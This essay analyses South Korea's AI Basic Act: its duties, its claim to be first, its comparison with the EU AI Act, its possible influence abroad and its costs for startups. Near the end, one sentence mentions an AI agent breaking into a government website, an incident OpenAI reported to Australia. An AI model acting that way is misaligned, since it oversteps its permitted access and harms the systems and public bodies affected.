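# Does South Korea gain or lose by regulating AI first?

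## What the law requires and in what sense it came first

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is a framework law that supports the domestic AI industry and places duties on companies that supply AI. Officials presented it as the first comprehensive AI law in full force anywhere and expected that acting early would give Seoul influence over other countries' rules. Critics replied that the first country to regulate suffers from mistakes that later ones can avoid. Civil society groups complained that the law protects people too little.

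In November 2025, before the law took effect, the government opened the draft of the detailed rules to public comment. Campaigners called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry voices warned that it would "hinder AI competitiveness", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (2025).

### From the first bill to January 2026

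The Ministry of Science and ICT, which now administers the Act, dates the first bill to July 2020 in its statement on the law's passage (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024). That was nine months before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, but South Korea finished its law after the EU did.

Much of the delay came from a dispute over one principle, "allow first, regulate later." *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes how the ministry tried to write it into the law so that companies could launch AI products freely and the state would step in afterwards. Lawmakers had proposed eleven bills during the National Assembly's 2020–2024 term, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. Civic groups attacked the principle, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it, and the merged bill died when the term ended.

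The next Assembly started over with nineteen bills, which its science committee merged on 26 November 2024. By then the disputed principle was gone, and the European term "high-risk AI" had become "high-impact AI". The judiciary committee passed the merged bill on 17 December and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Both votes came in the weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and was impeached, but Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the bill had overwhelming support from both main camps.

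Few of those involved thought the text was finished. The chairman of the judiciary committee argued for passing it first and fixing any incomplete parts by amendment. Thirteen months later, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters, "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," in a briefing covered by *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Kim thought the country needed a foundation for continuing the discussion.

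Park argues, less charitably, that the ministry put speed above quality because it wanted to claim authority over AI, which every industry uses, before rival agencies could, and that committee members wanted credit for the first AI law. Park is a law professor at Seoul National University who advised the ministry against the European model in 2021 and later led the drafting of proposals to amend the Act, so this is the view of a participant who lost the argument. The evidence for haste is still solid, because two successive ministers publicly urged the Assembly to hurry, one in May 2024 and the other in December. Park infers the ministry's motive mostly from its history as a telecommunications regulator.

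The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, which left companies a year to prepare. But the statute leaves thresholds, procedures and many definitions to an enforcement decree, a government regulation. The ministry published a draft in September 2025, and the Cabinet enacted the final version on 21 January 2026. The law took effect the next day, when the ministry also issued its guidelines.

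### Who carries the duties

The statute defines AI broadly as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and language (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025, translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Its duties fall on AI business operators, which are companies that develop AI or build products or services on AI that others developed. The duties also apply to foreign companies whose systems affect users or markets in South Korea. National security systems are exempt.

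*인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a briefing for the content industry by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, classes OpenAI and the Korean search company Naver as developers. Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on top of AI models, is the other type of operator. A studio that makes a film clip with OpenAI's video generator counts only as a user, and users have no duties under the Act.

The Act distinguishes the users of an AI system from affected persons, the people about whom the system helps decide. Suppose an employer buys software that screens job applications from its developer, and the software rejects an applicant. Under the ministry's guidelines, the employer is the user and the applicant is an affected person. The developer owes most of the Act's protective duties to the employer. In Park's analysis, only the provision on impact assessments protects affected persons as such. Under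 the EU AI Act, the employer itself would owe duties to the applicant.

### Notice and labels

Most companies will encounter the Act through Article 31, which covers transparency. A company that offers a product or service using high-impact AI or generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) must tell users so in advance. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the notice can appear in a contract, a manual or the terms of service, or on the screen.

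The output needs a label too. If people could mistake an image, a voice or a video for the real thing, they must be able to recognise the label without software. For plainly artificial output, the company may use either a label that people can see or hear or a mark that only software can read, such as metadata in the file.

The labeling requirement also depends on where the output ends up. Inside a chatbot or a game, a logo or a notice in the interface is enough. According to the Korean technology outlet Digital Today, companies must label material more clearly once users can download or share it, and a company that chooses the invisible mark for an exported file must also inform the user by text or voice.

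The disclosure duty has exceptions. A company need not disclose AI use that is already obvious from the product's name or display, or label AI output that it uses only for internal business. Artistic works may carry the label in a way that does not spoil the enjoyment. The ministry's final guidelines, as summarized by the legal publisher Chambers, specify that the duty applies to operators and not to users. A person who makes a deepfake with somebody else's tool and posts it therefore does not violate this Act.

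Europe's labelling rules, which began to apply in August 2026, are similar to Korea's but somewhat stricter. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks and that deepfakes also need a label. A Korean company whose output is plainly artificial can use either a machine-readable mark or a label.

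### High-impact and high-performance AI

High-impact AI means AI that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights and that operates in a field on the statute's list. The list covers:

- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- health care systems and medical devices
- transport
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- decisions with a large effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and loans
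- decisions by public bodies about eligibility for services or the charges for them
- the assessment of pupils up to secondary school

The government can add fields by decree. A service must meet both parts of the definition, and the ministry applies them so narrowly that in January 2026 it knew of no domestic service that qualified.

Every operator must check before launch whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry for a ruling if in doubt. If the system is high-impact, the operator needs plans for managing risks and protecting users, and a person in charge of oversight. As far as is technically feasible, it must also be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and to outline the training data. It must keep the paperwork for five years and post the main points of its plans, with the name of the responsible person, on its premises or website.

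The impact assessment is the only instrument that covers the basic rights of the people concerned, but the duty to carry one out is weaker, since a company only "shall endeavor" to do so. Companies have a commercial incentive to comply because public agencies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have undergone an assessment.

Unlike the EU AI Act, the Korean law bans no AI practice outright.

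High-performance AI is a separate category based on a system's size and power, whatever its field. Under the decree, the system's training must have taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in total. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its operator must identify, assess and reduce risks from development through use, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and report the results to the ministry. When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in the world met all the conditions.

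### The domestic representative and the fines

A foreign AI company without an address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of these thresholds, here with the dollar figures of the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
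- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- a daily average of one million users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

A company that has already paid a fine for defying a ministry order also needs a representative, whatever its size. The representative files the company's safety reports for high-performance AI, asks for rulings on whether its AI is high-impact, and helps it carry out the measures required for high-impact AI.

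The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Jie repeats the official description, in which a company is fined only if it ignores a corrective order. Law firms read the text a little more strictly. According to the American firm Cooley, the ministry can also fine a company for failing to give advance notice of AI, failing to appoint a representative, or refusing an inspection, while a missing label leads to a corrective order first. These penalties have little effect so far because the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year.

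The European Commission can fine the providers of the most advanced AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, the level at which South Korea starts to require a representative, that would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum. The ratio is far higher for the largest companies in the industry.

### How much of the law is promotion

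Officials often answer complaints about red tape by saying that 80 to 90 percent of the law's text is about promoting AI. Readers can roughly check this against the official list of articles, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) publishes with an English translation.

The Act now has 46 articles, including three that lawmakers added after the original version. Six articles (31 to 36), or 13 percent, place duties on companies. Adding the articles on investigations, penalties and fines raises the share to about 20 percent. Nineteen articles, or 41 percent, support the industry, counting those in the chapter on technology and industry and two on funding and statistics. By that count, promotion is the largest part of the law but not nine tenths of it. The official figure holds if "promotion" means everything other than duties and enforcement, which includes the definitions, the ethics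 principles and the rules for a government committee.

Those articles provide tools for industrial policy. The ministry must draw up a national AI plan every three years. The law authorises public support for research, training data, data centres, regional AI clusters, start-ups, specialist staff and expansion abroad, with special treatment for small and medium-sized companies. It also gives a permanent legal basis to the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the president chairs, and to an AI Safety Institute.

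One claim that the Act came first is based on this mixture and has little to do with regulating early. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, 김 and 오마르 (2025) call the Act the world's first law to combine AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation. They think the promotional part could serve as a model for other countries but fear that the regulatory part will undermine it.

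### First at what?

The ministry did not always call the law a first; in December 2024 it described the Act as the second of its kind in the world. Choi, a Korean law professor, wrote the same after the vote. So did 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of AI in social security, and the International Trade Administration, in *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*. The Korean press uses both descriptions. In January 2026 the 비즈한국 headline *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect* matched the official description. In August 이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화*, a report for the news site ZDNet Korea, called the European law the world's first AI law and said the Korean one was fully in force.

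A country can be first to adopt a law, bring it into force, apply all of it, or impose binding rules on the most powerful models, so this need not be a contradiction. The South Korean dates below come from the ministry and Park, and the European dates from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Step | South Korea | European Union |
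|---|---|---|
| First bill or proposal | July 2020 | 21 April 2021 |
| Final vote | 26 December 2024 | 21 May 2024 |
| Entry into force | 22 January 2026 | 1 August 2024 |
| Bans on certain practices | none | 2 February 2025; more from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for the most advanced models | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 |
| Notice and labelling | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks in some older systems |
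| Duties for high-impact (in Europe "high-risk") AI | 22 January 2026 | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Power to fine providers of advanced models | deferred until at least January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

Europe adopted its AI law seven months before South Korea did. South Korea may not have been second either, because Peru passed a law on AI in July 2023. Park counts Peru's law among those that set common rules across all industries, although its title is about promoting the use of AI for economic and social development.

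South Korea was also not the first country to bring an AI law into force. The EU AI Act had been in force for almost eighteen months when the Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. Italy's national AI law, which supplements the EU act, took effect on 10 October 2025. Vietnam had AI provisions in force from 1 January 2026 as part of a wider law on the digital technology industry, and replaced them with a separate AI act on 1 March. Peru's implementing regulation took effect on the same day as the Korean law.

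Whether the Korean Act is the first or second "comprehensive" AI law depends on which other countries' laws count as comprehensive, and there is no agreed definition. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it relies on guidance and cooperation and carries no penalties. Japan does share South Korea's ambition to lead. Under the official version of its law at Japanese Law Translation, the country is to "endeavor to play a leading role" in international cooperation on AI. Kazakhstan also has a dedicated AI law, with risk-based oversight of the owners, operators and users of AI systems, according to *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's survey of AI rules around the world.

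Officials' weakest claim concerns the most powerful models, often called frontier models. They described the safety duties for these models as a world-first legislative step, and Jie's report contrasts the Korean approach with a European one that looks only at how AI is applied. But the EU AI Act also regulates the models themselves. Since 2 August 2025, more than five months before the Korean law took effect, providers of the most advanced models have had to notify the Commission of them and to assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before the Korean law. South Korea can still say that no single country had previously bound frontier models by a national law of this type,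 because the EU is a union of states and California is one state of a federation.

South Korea has a good claim to be the first to apply its law in full. Park, a critic of the Act, also calls it the world's earliest fully implemented law of its type. Europe is phasing its rules in over four years, whereas South Korea's rules on notice, labels, high-impact AI, safety and the representative all took effect on a single day, although later amendments have added parts. But the Korean ministry is still in its grace period, and without fines the duties are only partly in force. Europe has therefore overtaken South Korea in enforcement on the most advanced models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from their providers, order changes to a model, have it withdrawn from the market and impose fines.

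For high-impact AI, by contrast, South Korea came first, and its lead has grown. Europe's rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, about six months after South Korea's, but the EU amended its law to delay them by sixteen months. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A Korean company whose hiring software meets the ministry's narrow test for high-impact AI has needed a risk management plan since January 2026, while a European competitor has until December 2027. South Korea's lead is now more than 22 months, mostly because of the EU's delay.

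## How an early law could shape other countries' rules

South Korea's lead in regulating high-impact AI brings influence only if companies or governments elsewhere follow it. Officials expected them to. Jie (2026) set out their case in *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*, published in the Korea Herald on 12 January, ten days before the law took effect. They argued that, with the US Congress deadlocked over AI legislation and the EU revising its own rules, a country that acted first could influence international norms on AI ethics and safety before they settled, and have more say than its size would suggest. Officials tied this to a larger ambition of making South Korea one of the top three AI powers, alongside the United States and China.

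Jie paraphrases most of this case and names no official who made it. Lim Mun-yeong, the standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, made a narrower argument on the record. "We can't delay indefinitely," Lim said, because delay would weaken South Korea in the global AI race. That argument supports having a law soon but not having one before every other country, and it would have supported a law that took effect six months later equally well.

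An international law professor at a university in Seoul told Jie anonymously that the effort felt like "a policy race for headlines". The professor thought credibility abroad takes coherence and inclusiveness as well as speed. Markus Beham, a co-chair of the International Bar Association's human rights law committee, made a similar objection in the association's magazine, saying that pioneering regulation for its own sake is counterproductive (Mulrenan, 2026, *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*). These are mostly complaints about motive, but other governments could still copy a law passed for the headlines.

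The claim that the Act was already having an effect abroad also appeared in January. On the 6th, officials from several countries discussed AI policy at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas. Broadband Breakfast's *CES26* (2026) described the European and Korean laws, in the reporter's words, as beginning to "shape global standards". Choi Hyung-du, a member of the National Assembly and a lead architect of the Act, said on the panel that AI development depends on computing hardware, good data that can cross borders, and trust, which countries should build through shared standards rather than outright restrictions. This is a more modest claim, because countries can share standards without adopting South Korea's. Vic Fedeli, a minister in the Canadian province of Ontario, said on the same panel that no single jurisdiction could govern AI alone.

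### How rules cross borders

A theory in *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) supports the hope that one jurisdiction's rules will reach the rest of the world. The paper analysed how EU rules on matters from competition and privacy to health and the environment came to bind companies far outside Europe. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, thought the EU was the only jurisdiction with unilateral influence across so many areas of law.

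Rules can spread through company practice, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. A company that sells in Europe has to meet the European standard there. If it finds one version of its product cheaper to run than several, it applies that standard everywhere, without any foreign government having to act. Rules can also spread through legislation, the de jure effect, when foreign governments adopt rules like the EU's. Local companies that already comply sometimes lobby for this. A government with few specialists may also borrow from the EU's text, which is detailed and available in several languages, to save the work of writing its own.

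South Korea has itself copied foreign rules. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critique from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), notes that observers counted South Korea among the countries "falling in line with Europe" on data protection. ITIF objects that such copying leaves countries with rules that ignore local conditions and that the people affected had no democratic say in. The same objection would apply to countries that copied South Korea's AI law.

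In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, names five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet to set rules for the world through its market:

- a large consumer market
- the capacity to regulate
- the political will to make strict rules
- targets that cannot move away from the rules
- products that companies cannot easily, or do not want to, split by country

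South Korea falls furthest short on market size. It has 51 million people (Kim 2026, *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*), while the EU has about 450 million. Bradford's figure of "over 500 million" for the EU, in Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World*, is older and seems to include Britain. At market exchange rates, South Korea produces a little under 2 percent of the world's output and the EU roughly a sixth. Bradford argues that few global companies can do without the European market. Many more could do without South Korea's, or at least bring their newest products there late.

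South Korea does much better on regulatory capacity. Bradford ties capacity to income per head rather than total output, partly because richer consumers care more about protective rules. For this reason, Bradford doubts that China will soon match the EU. South Korea's income per head, adjusted for prices, is close to the EU average. The country also has an experienced ministry, though the ministry was still finishing its guidelines on the day the law took effect.

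The Korean Act's mildness weakens its potential influence abroad. A company that already meets stricter rules elsewhere has nothing to change when a milder one arrives. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that a rule must be stricter than others in some respect to have an effect abroad. Their study, published while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, tried to predict which parts of it would spread. The Korean Act bans no practice, its labelling rules are a little looser than Europe's, and its fines are far lower.

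Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) suggested that South Korea could become the global leader in AI safety regulation because the EU was pausing some of its rules. This is partly right for high-impact AI, where South Korea's duties are stricter for now because Europe will have no equivalent in force until December 2027. But no domestic service was known to fall under those duties when they took effect, so they gave companies no clear reason to change their products.

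South Korea meets the fourth condition about as well as the EU does. Consumers stay where they are, whereas investors can move their capital when a government tightens financial rules. The Act also applies to foreign companies, so a developer cannot escape it by moving its laboratory to Singapore.

### One version or two

Bradford gives the most weight to the last condition, whether a company can split its product by country. Technology can make this hard, as when engineers build privacy protection into a product from the start. The law can also make it hard, since companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and leave it undone in another. Even when splitting is possible, it can be too expensive, or awkward for a company that doesn't want to tell some customers that it protects them less than others.

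A small calculation shows how this condition interacts with market size. Let P be a company's profit in South Korea before compliance costs, S the cost of a separate Korean version, and G the cost of applying the Korean rule worldwide. The company can leave the country and earn nothing there, build the Korean version and keep P − S, or change its product everywhere and keep P − G. The Korean rule spreads only if G is below both S and P. The comparison follows Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning, but the numbers below are invented.

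| Situation | P | S | G | Profit with a separate version | Profit with one version worldwide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product easy to split | 20 | 3 | 8 | 17 | 12 | Separate Korean version |
| Product hard to split | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | Korean rule worldwide |
| Very costly rule | 20 | 30 | 25 | −10 | −5 | Leave South Korea |
| Very costly rule, market nine times as large | 180 | 30 | 25 | 150 | 155 | Rule worldwide |

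With P at 20, S at 3 and G at 8, the company builds a Korean version, and customers elsewhere see no change. It would do the same if P were 180, because S would still be lower than G. Market size decides the outcome only when the rule is very costly. The company then withdraws the product from a country of South Korea's size, but changes it worldwide to stay in the EU.

The size of a country's market also affects G, the cost of changing the product for customers outside the country that made the rule. For a Korean rule, those customers make up nearly the whole world economy. If the change costs the same per customer, G is therefore somewhat higher for a Korean rule than for the same rule from the EU.

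Companies can show the Act's notices and labels only to Korean users at little cost. Siegmann and Anderljung expected Europe's transparency rules to have only a weak effect abroad for the same reason, since a company might only need to show European users a disclaimer at the start of a chat. Companies might still keep labels everywhere if customers came to see them as a sign of quality, or if removing them looked dishonest.

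Korea's rules for high-impact AI seem more likely to spread for some uses than for others. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the European rules would probably spread for medical devices and for some systems that manage workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets tend to be regional. Korea's list of high-impact uses includes both kinds. The duties, mainly risk management, record-keeping and explanation, are close to the ones they considered most likely to spread. If the Act did apply to a foreign maker of diagnostic software, the company might well use a single risk management process for every country, since each extra customer adds little work.

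The safety duties for high-performance AI are the hardest to confine to one country. A developer trains a large model once and then offers it in many markets, so it can hardly manage the risks of development for South Korea alone. But no known model fell under these duties either when they took effect, and the developers most likely to come under them later already had to do similar work under the EU AI Act. Where two laws require the same work, the second adds almost none and isn't the reason the company does it everywhere. Likewise, 이 and 남 reported in August that Korean industry expected European enforcement to have little additional effect at home, where the Korean Act already applied.

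The calculation also assumes that the company obeys the law. If P, S and G are in billions of won, the maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.03, a hundredth of the cost of even the cheap Korean version. A fine this small adds little to the other reasons companies have to comply, which are reputation, orders from the ministry and public contracts.

An account from inside the industry best fits the case in which companies make separate versions for different markets. Frederico Costa, head of AI policy for Asia and the Pacific at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, spoke at an AI conference in Seoul on 6 October 2026. 김 (2026), in *같은 AI도 나라 바뀌면 다시 만들어야"…AWS가 짚은 규제 장벽*, reports his complaint that companies have to rebuild the same service slightly differently for each market as national rules multiply. Costa said the largest cost rarely comes from any single country's regulation.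 Companies that applied the strictest rule everywhere would avoid this problem or have much less of it.

Korean rules may spread more readily through Korean exporters than through foreign multinationals. Siegmann and Anderljung raise this possibility for China, whose rules could spread through its companies' exports. A Korean company's original product would already comply with Korean law, so the company would have to make a separate version to drop the Korean requirements abroad. If a label or a risk file does no harm there, it is easiest to leave it in. The size of this effect depends on how much Korean AI sells in other countries.

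### What a mid-sized country can do instead

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels through which governments come to adopt foreign rules. Two depend on a powerful market. Multinational companies lobby other governments to match a rule they already follow everywhere, or a large economy attaches conditions to trade. South Korea has little to gain from these two, but it can still offer its law as a blueprint and press its ideas in international negotiations and institutions.

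A government may copy another country's AI law before anyone knows how it works in practice, or wait for good results. Governments that did not want to wait could copy the EU's law, which was finished before South Korea's and remained available as a model after Brussels postponed some of its duties. South Korea's early start should give it more influence over governments that want to see results. By the time the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply, the Korean ministry could have almost two years of experience with similar duties. It will gain that experience only if some services fall under those duties, and the narrow test for high-impact AI makes that less likely. So far, foreign officials could learn more from South Korea about introducing an AI law gently than about enforcing one.

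Other governments can read the Act in English, in the ministry's version or CSET's, and it shows how to combine industrial support and regulation in one statute. Junho Lee, a partner at the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told Mulrenan that if the law operates effectively, it could become "a meaningful reference point" for other countries in the region that want both to grow their AI industry and to protect citizens.

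The Act is harder to copy than the European one, though. Bradford thinks EU rules spread partly because they are precise and detailed. The Korean statute leaves many specifics to the enforcement decree, so a government that copied only the statute would still have to do most of the technical work. The Act also has no equivalent of Europe's mandatory conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the design of these assessments might be the most important thing Europe exported.

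A mid-sized country has a better chance of shaping other countries' rules through standards bodies. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), experts from member countries draft technical standards together, and each full member has one vote regardless of population. Companies then adopt the standards voluntarily or because customers ask for them. The Korean Act supports this work. The Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a summary published in Vietnam, lists a duty to cooperate with international standards organisations and support for research on international standards. The science minister may also designate an AI policy centre whose tasks include developing and spreading international norms.

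This route is also the closest to Choi Hyung-du's remarks in Las Vegas, but it doesn't require a country to regulate first, or at all. Costa proposed a remedy for conflicting national rules and gave as examples ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published its voluntary framework even though Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

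Hosting a summit is another way for a government without a large market to influence other countries' rules. South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. California's law now requires large developers to publish such frameworks, so the rules that spread later resemble the Seoul promises more than anything specific to the Korean Act. South Korea can claim only part of the credit, since Britain had started the series of summits and some companies had already written such frameworks. The summit also took place seven months before the Assembly passed the Act, so its influence did not come from the law.

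The governments at the summit also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, a month before the vote. The Act now lists the institute's tasks, including analysing risks, researching ways to assess safety and cooperating with partners abroad. An institute gains influence when others adopt its tests, and developing such tests takes skilled staff and access to models. The law can help by making the institute permanent, but it can do little about the quality of the tests.

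### Who has followed

When two countries have similar laws, it is difficult to tell whether one borrowed from the other or both responded to the same need, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out. A foreign law or bill that cites the Korean Act, or adopts a feature unique to it, would be better evidence of borrowing. By December 2026 there was no known example of either.

Vietnam is one of the most likely places to find the Korean Act's influence. Its government was preparing an AI law in the second half of 2025, when the Korean Act was already finished and public. The Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's long summary, dated 1 October 2025, covers the Act from its definitions to its support for start-ups, so Vietnamese officials could easily learn what it contained.

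There is little sign that they used them. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's Draft AI Law Racing Toward Regulation with EU Inspirations* found that the draft's rules on general-purpose models drew heavily on European concepts. The draft set basic duties for all such models and further ones, such as adversarial testing and incident reporting, for models that pose systemic risks. In *XÂY DỰNG KHUNG PHÁP LÝ VỀ TRÍ TUỆ NHÂN TẠO*, the Vietnamese scholars Thái, Nguyễn and Nguyễn also looked elsewhere, choosing the EU, Japan and Britain as the three representative models from which Vietnam could learn. The science minister, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, spoke in general terms of drawing selectively on international legislation when he presented the draft to the National Assembly, according to the Vietnamese science journal VJST.

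One Vietnamese official, Ho Duc Thang, who directs an institute at the science ministry, said the law would make Vietnam one of the first countries with a specialised AI law, "alongside the EU, South Korea, and Japan" (Bảo Bình, 2025). He presented South Korea as a fellow pioneer, not as a source of rules. South Korea may still have influenced Vietnam if the chance to join a small group of early movers made legislating more attractive. But Vietnam passed its law on 10 December 2025, six weeks before the Korean one took effect, so it could not have learned from how the Korean law worked in practice.

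The Korean Act served as a warning in Taiwan. In August 2025, Chiang and Chan described in *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law* how the Act had caused disputes over its definitions and whom it regulates. The industry observers in their article concluded that an AI law should promote industry and avoid excessive obligations. If Taiwanese lawmakers took that advice, the Korean Act did influence Taiwan's rules.

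Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026, eight days before South Korea's. It has only 20 clauses, and Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* recommends it to the region, so governments looking for an Asian example have a shorter alternative to South Korea's law. PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different* compares the laws of Japan, South Korea, Vietnam and Taiwan and stresses their sharp differences, which suggests that the Korean Act has not set a pattern for later laws in Asia. American lawyers tend to see South Korea as a follower. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, for example, describes it as following the EU and Colorado, a US state with its own AI law.

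Rules for the most powerful models spread quickly in 2026. 김 (2026) surveyed them in November in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*. California requires large developers to disclose how they manage safety and protects employees who report risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, requires companies to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state has begun registering those companies. Australia has announced a plan for independent evaluations, mandatory incident reports and a new regulator.

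The Korean safety duties are similar, and 김 describes them alongside the others but does not report that the others borrowed from them. The more immediate background to Australia's plan is an AI agent's break-in to a government website, which OpenAI reported to the Australian government in September. The government judged that it had received too little information about the incident, and it published the plan together with the results of its review. The laws also differ in how they determine which companies are covered. Some US states use the size of the developer as well as the model, while South Korea's three-part test is based only on the system.

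California's law and the Korean decree both use a training threshold of 10^26 operations, probably because both took it from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, more than a year before the Korean Assembly voted. The shared number is therefore weak evidence that California followed South Korea. Australia has not yet decided exactly whom its rules will cover. If it adopted South Korea's three-part test, that would be the first clear case of imitation.

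The most direct testimony that anyone abroad is learning from South Korea comes from Costa, who said in the October speech that AWS often points to the country as an important lesson when it talks to governments developing their own AI rules. Ideas could plausibly spread this way, since a global cloud company meets officials in many countries. But AWS sells AI services, so it has an interest in how strictly governments regulate them, and Costa was speaking to a Korean audience.

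Costa specifically praised South Korea's decision to devote the first year to guidance rather than enforcement, which gave companies and officials time to make the duties workable, and called this the right order. The advice may be sound, and a regulator without an interest in the matter might give it too. But it concerns only timing and gives no reason to adopt the Korean rules on labels, high-impact AI or safety. A government that followed it would copy the grace period, which it could add to almost any AI law.

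## Legal certainty and compliance costs for Korean startups

Korean companies have had to work under the Act since January 2026. Officials see this as an advantage because companies can plan for rules they know. Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, repeated the argument in November. According to the Electronic Times, a Korean daily, he wants every ministry to follow the Act when writing its own AI legislation, so that companies can predict the rules and citizens can feel safe.

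In a country without an AI law, a startup that wants to build a hiring tool has to guess whether a law will come and what it will require. The startup may delay the product, or build it and have to change it later. A law ends this guesswork only if the founders can tell whether it covers them and what they have to do.

전 (2025), in *AI기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a think-tank report from March 2025, found that Korean companies thought the new law had eased policy uncertainty somewhat and would bring more state support. They also feared that the vague definition of high-impact AI would let the government apply it very widely.

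By the day the law took effect, startups were talking mostly about its vagueness. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of Startup Alliance, which supports Korean startups, said many founders were frustrated that key details were still unsettled. Lim summed up their mood in Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026): "Why do we have to be the first to do this?"

Regulating first has a practical disadvantage for startups. Companies in a country that regulates later can look at how an earlier regulator treated products like theirs. Korean founders had no such record for high-impact AI, because Europe's rules for similar systems did not yet apply.

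But much of the early confusion had a domestic cause, the late decree and guidelines. Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, wrote that they left companies with virtually no time to prepare. That is a little harsh, because a draft decree had been public since September 2025, but nobody could rely on a draft. The government could have finished its rules six months earlier, or started the law six months later, without giving up much of its lead over Europe.

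The final rules and guidelines ran to 420 pages, according to Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* The article describes a mid-sized AI startup whose only policy employee had to go through them one by one and could do almost nothing else. The employee thought the company was fairly lucky because many others had nobody to do this work. The reading takes as long at a company of ten people as at one of ten thousand, so the cost per employee is far higher at the smaller company.

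### How a company tests its own system

The hardest of those pages explain how a company checks whether its own system is high-impact AI.

The test starts with whether the company is an AI business operator. 정 and 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, give the example of an online shop that builds another company's language model into its customer service chatbot. The shop is an operator because it offers customers a service that runs on AI. A company does not become an operator just because its staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents.

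An operator then checks whether its system is used in a field the statute lists. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* presents advice from Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Yoon & Yang, who stresses that coverage depends on how the AI is used, not on the company's industry. A car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is using it in a listed field. The item on hiring and loans is open-ended, because the statute names the two only as examples of decisions that greatly affect a person's rights. Lee thinks it could also cover staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting.

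To qualify, a system must be used in a listed field and its possible harm must be serious. Under the ministry's guidelines, a company weighs how widely a risk would spread, how severe it is, how often it would occur and what would happen if the system failed. Lee compares two hiring tools. One corrects typing errors in applications and only assists the people who read them. The other scores and ranks applicants, and so in effect decides who is rejected.

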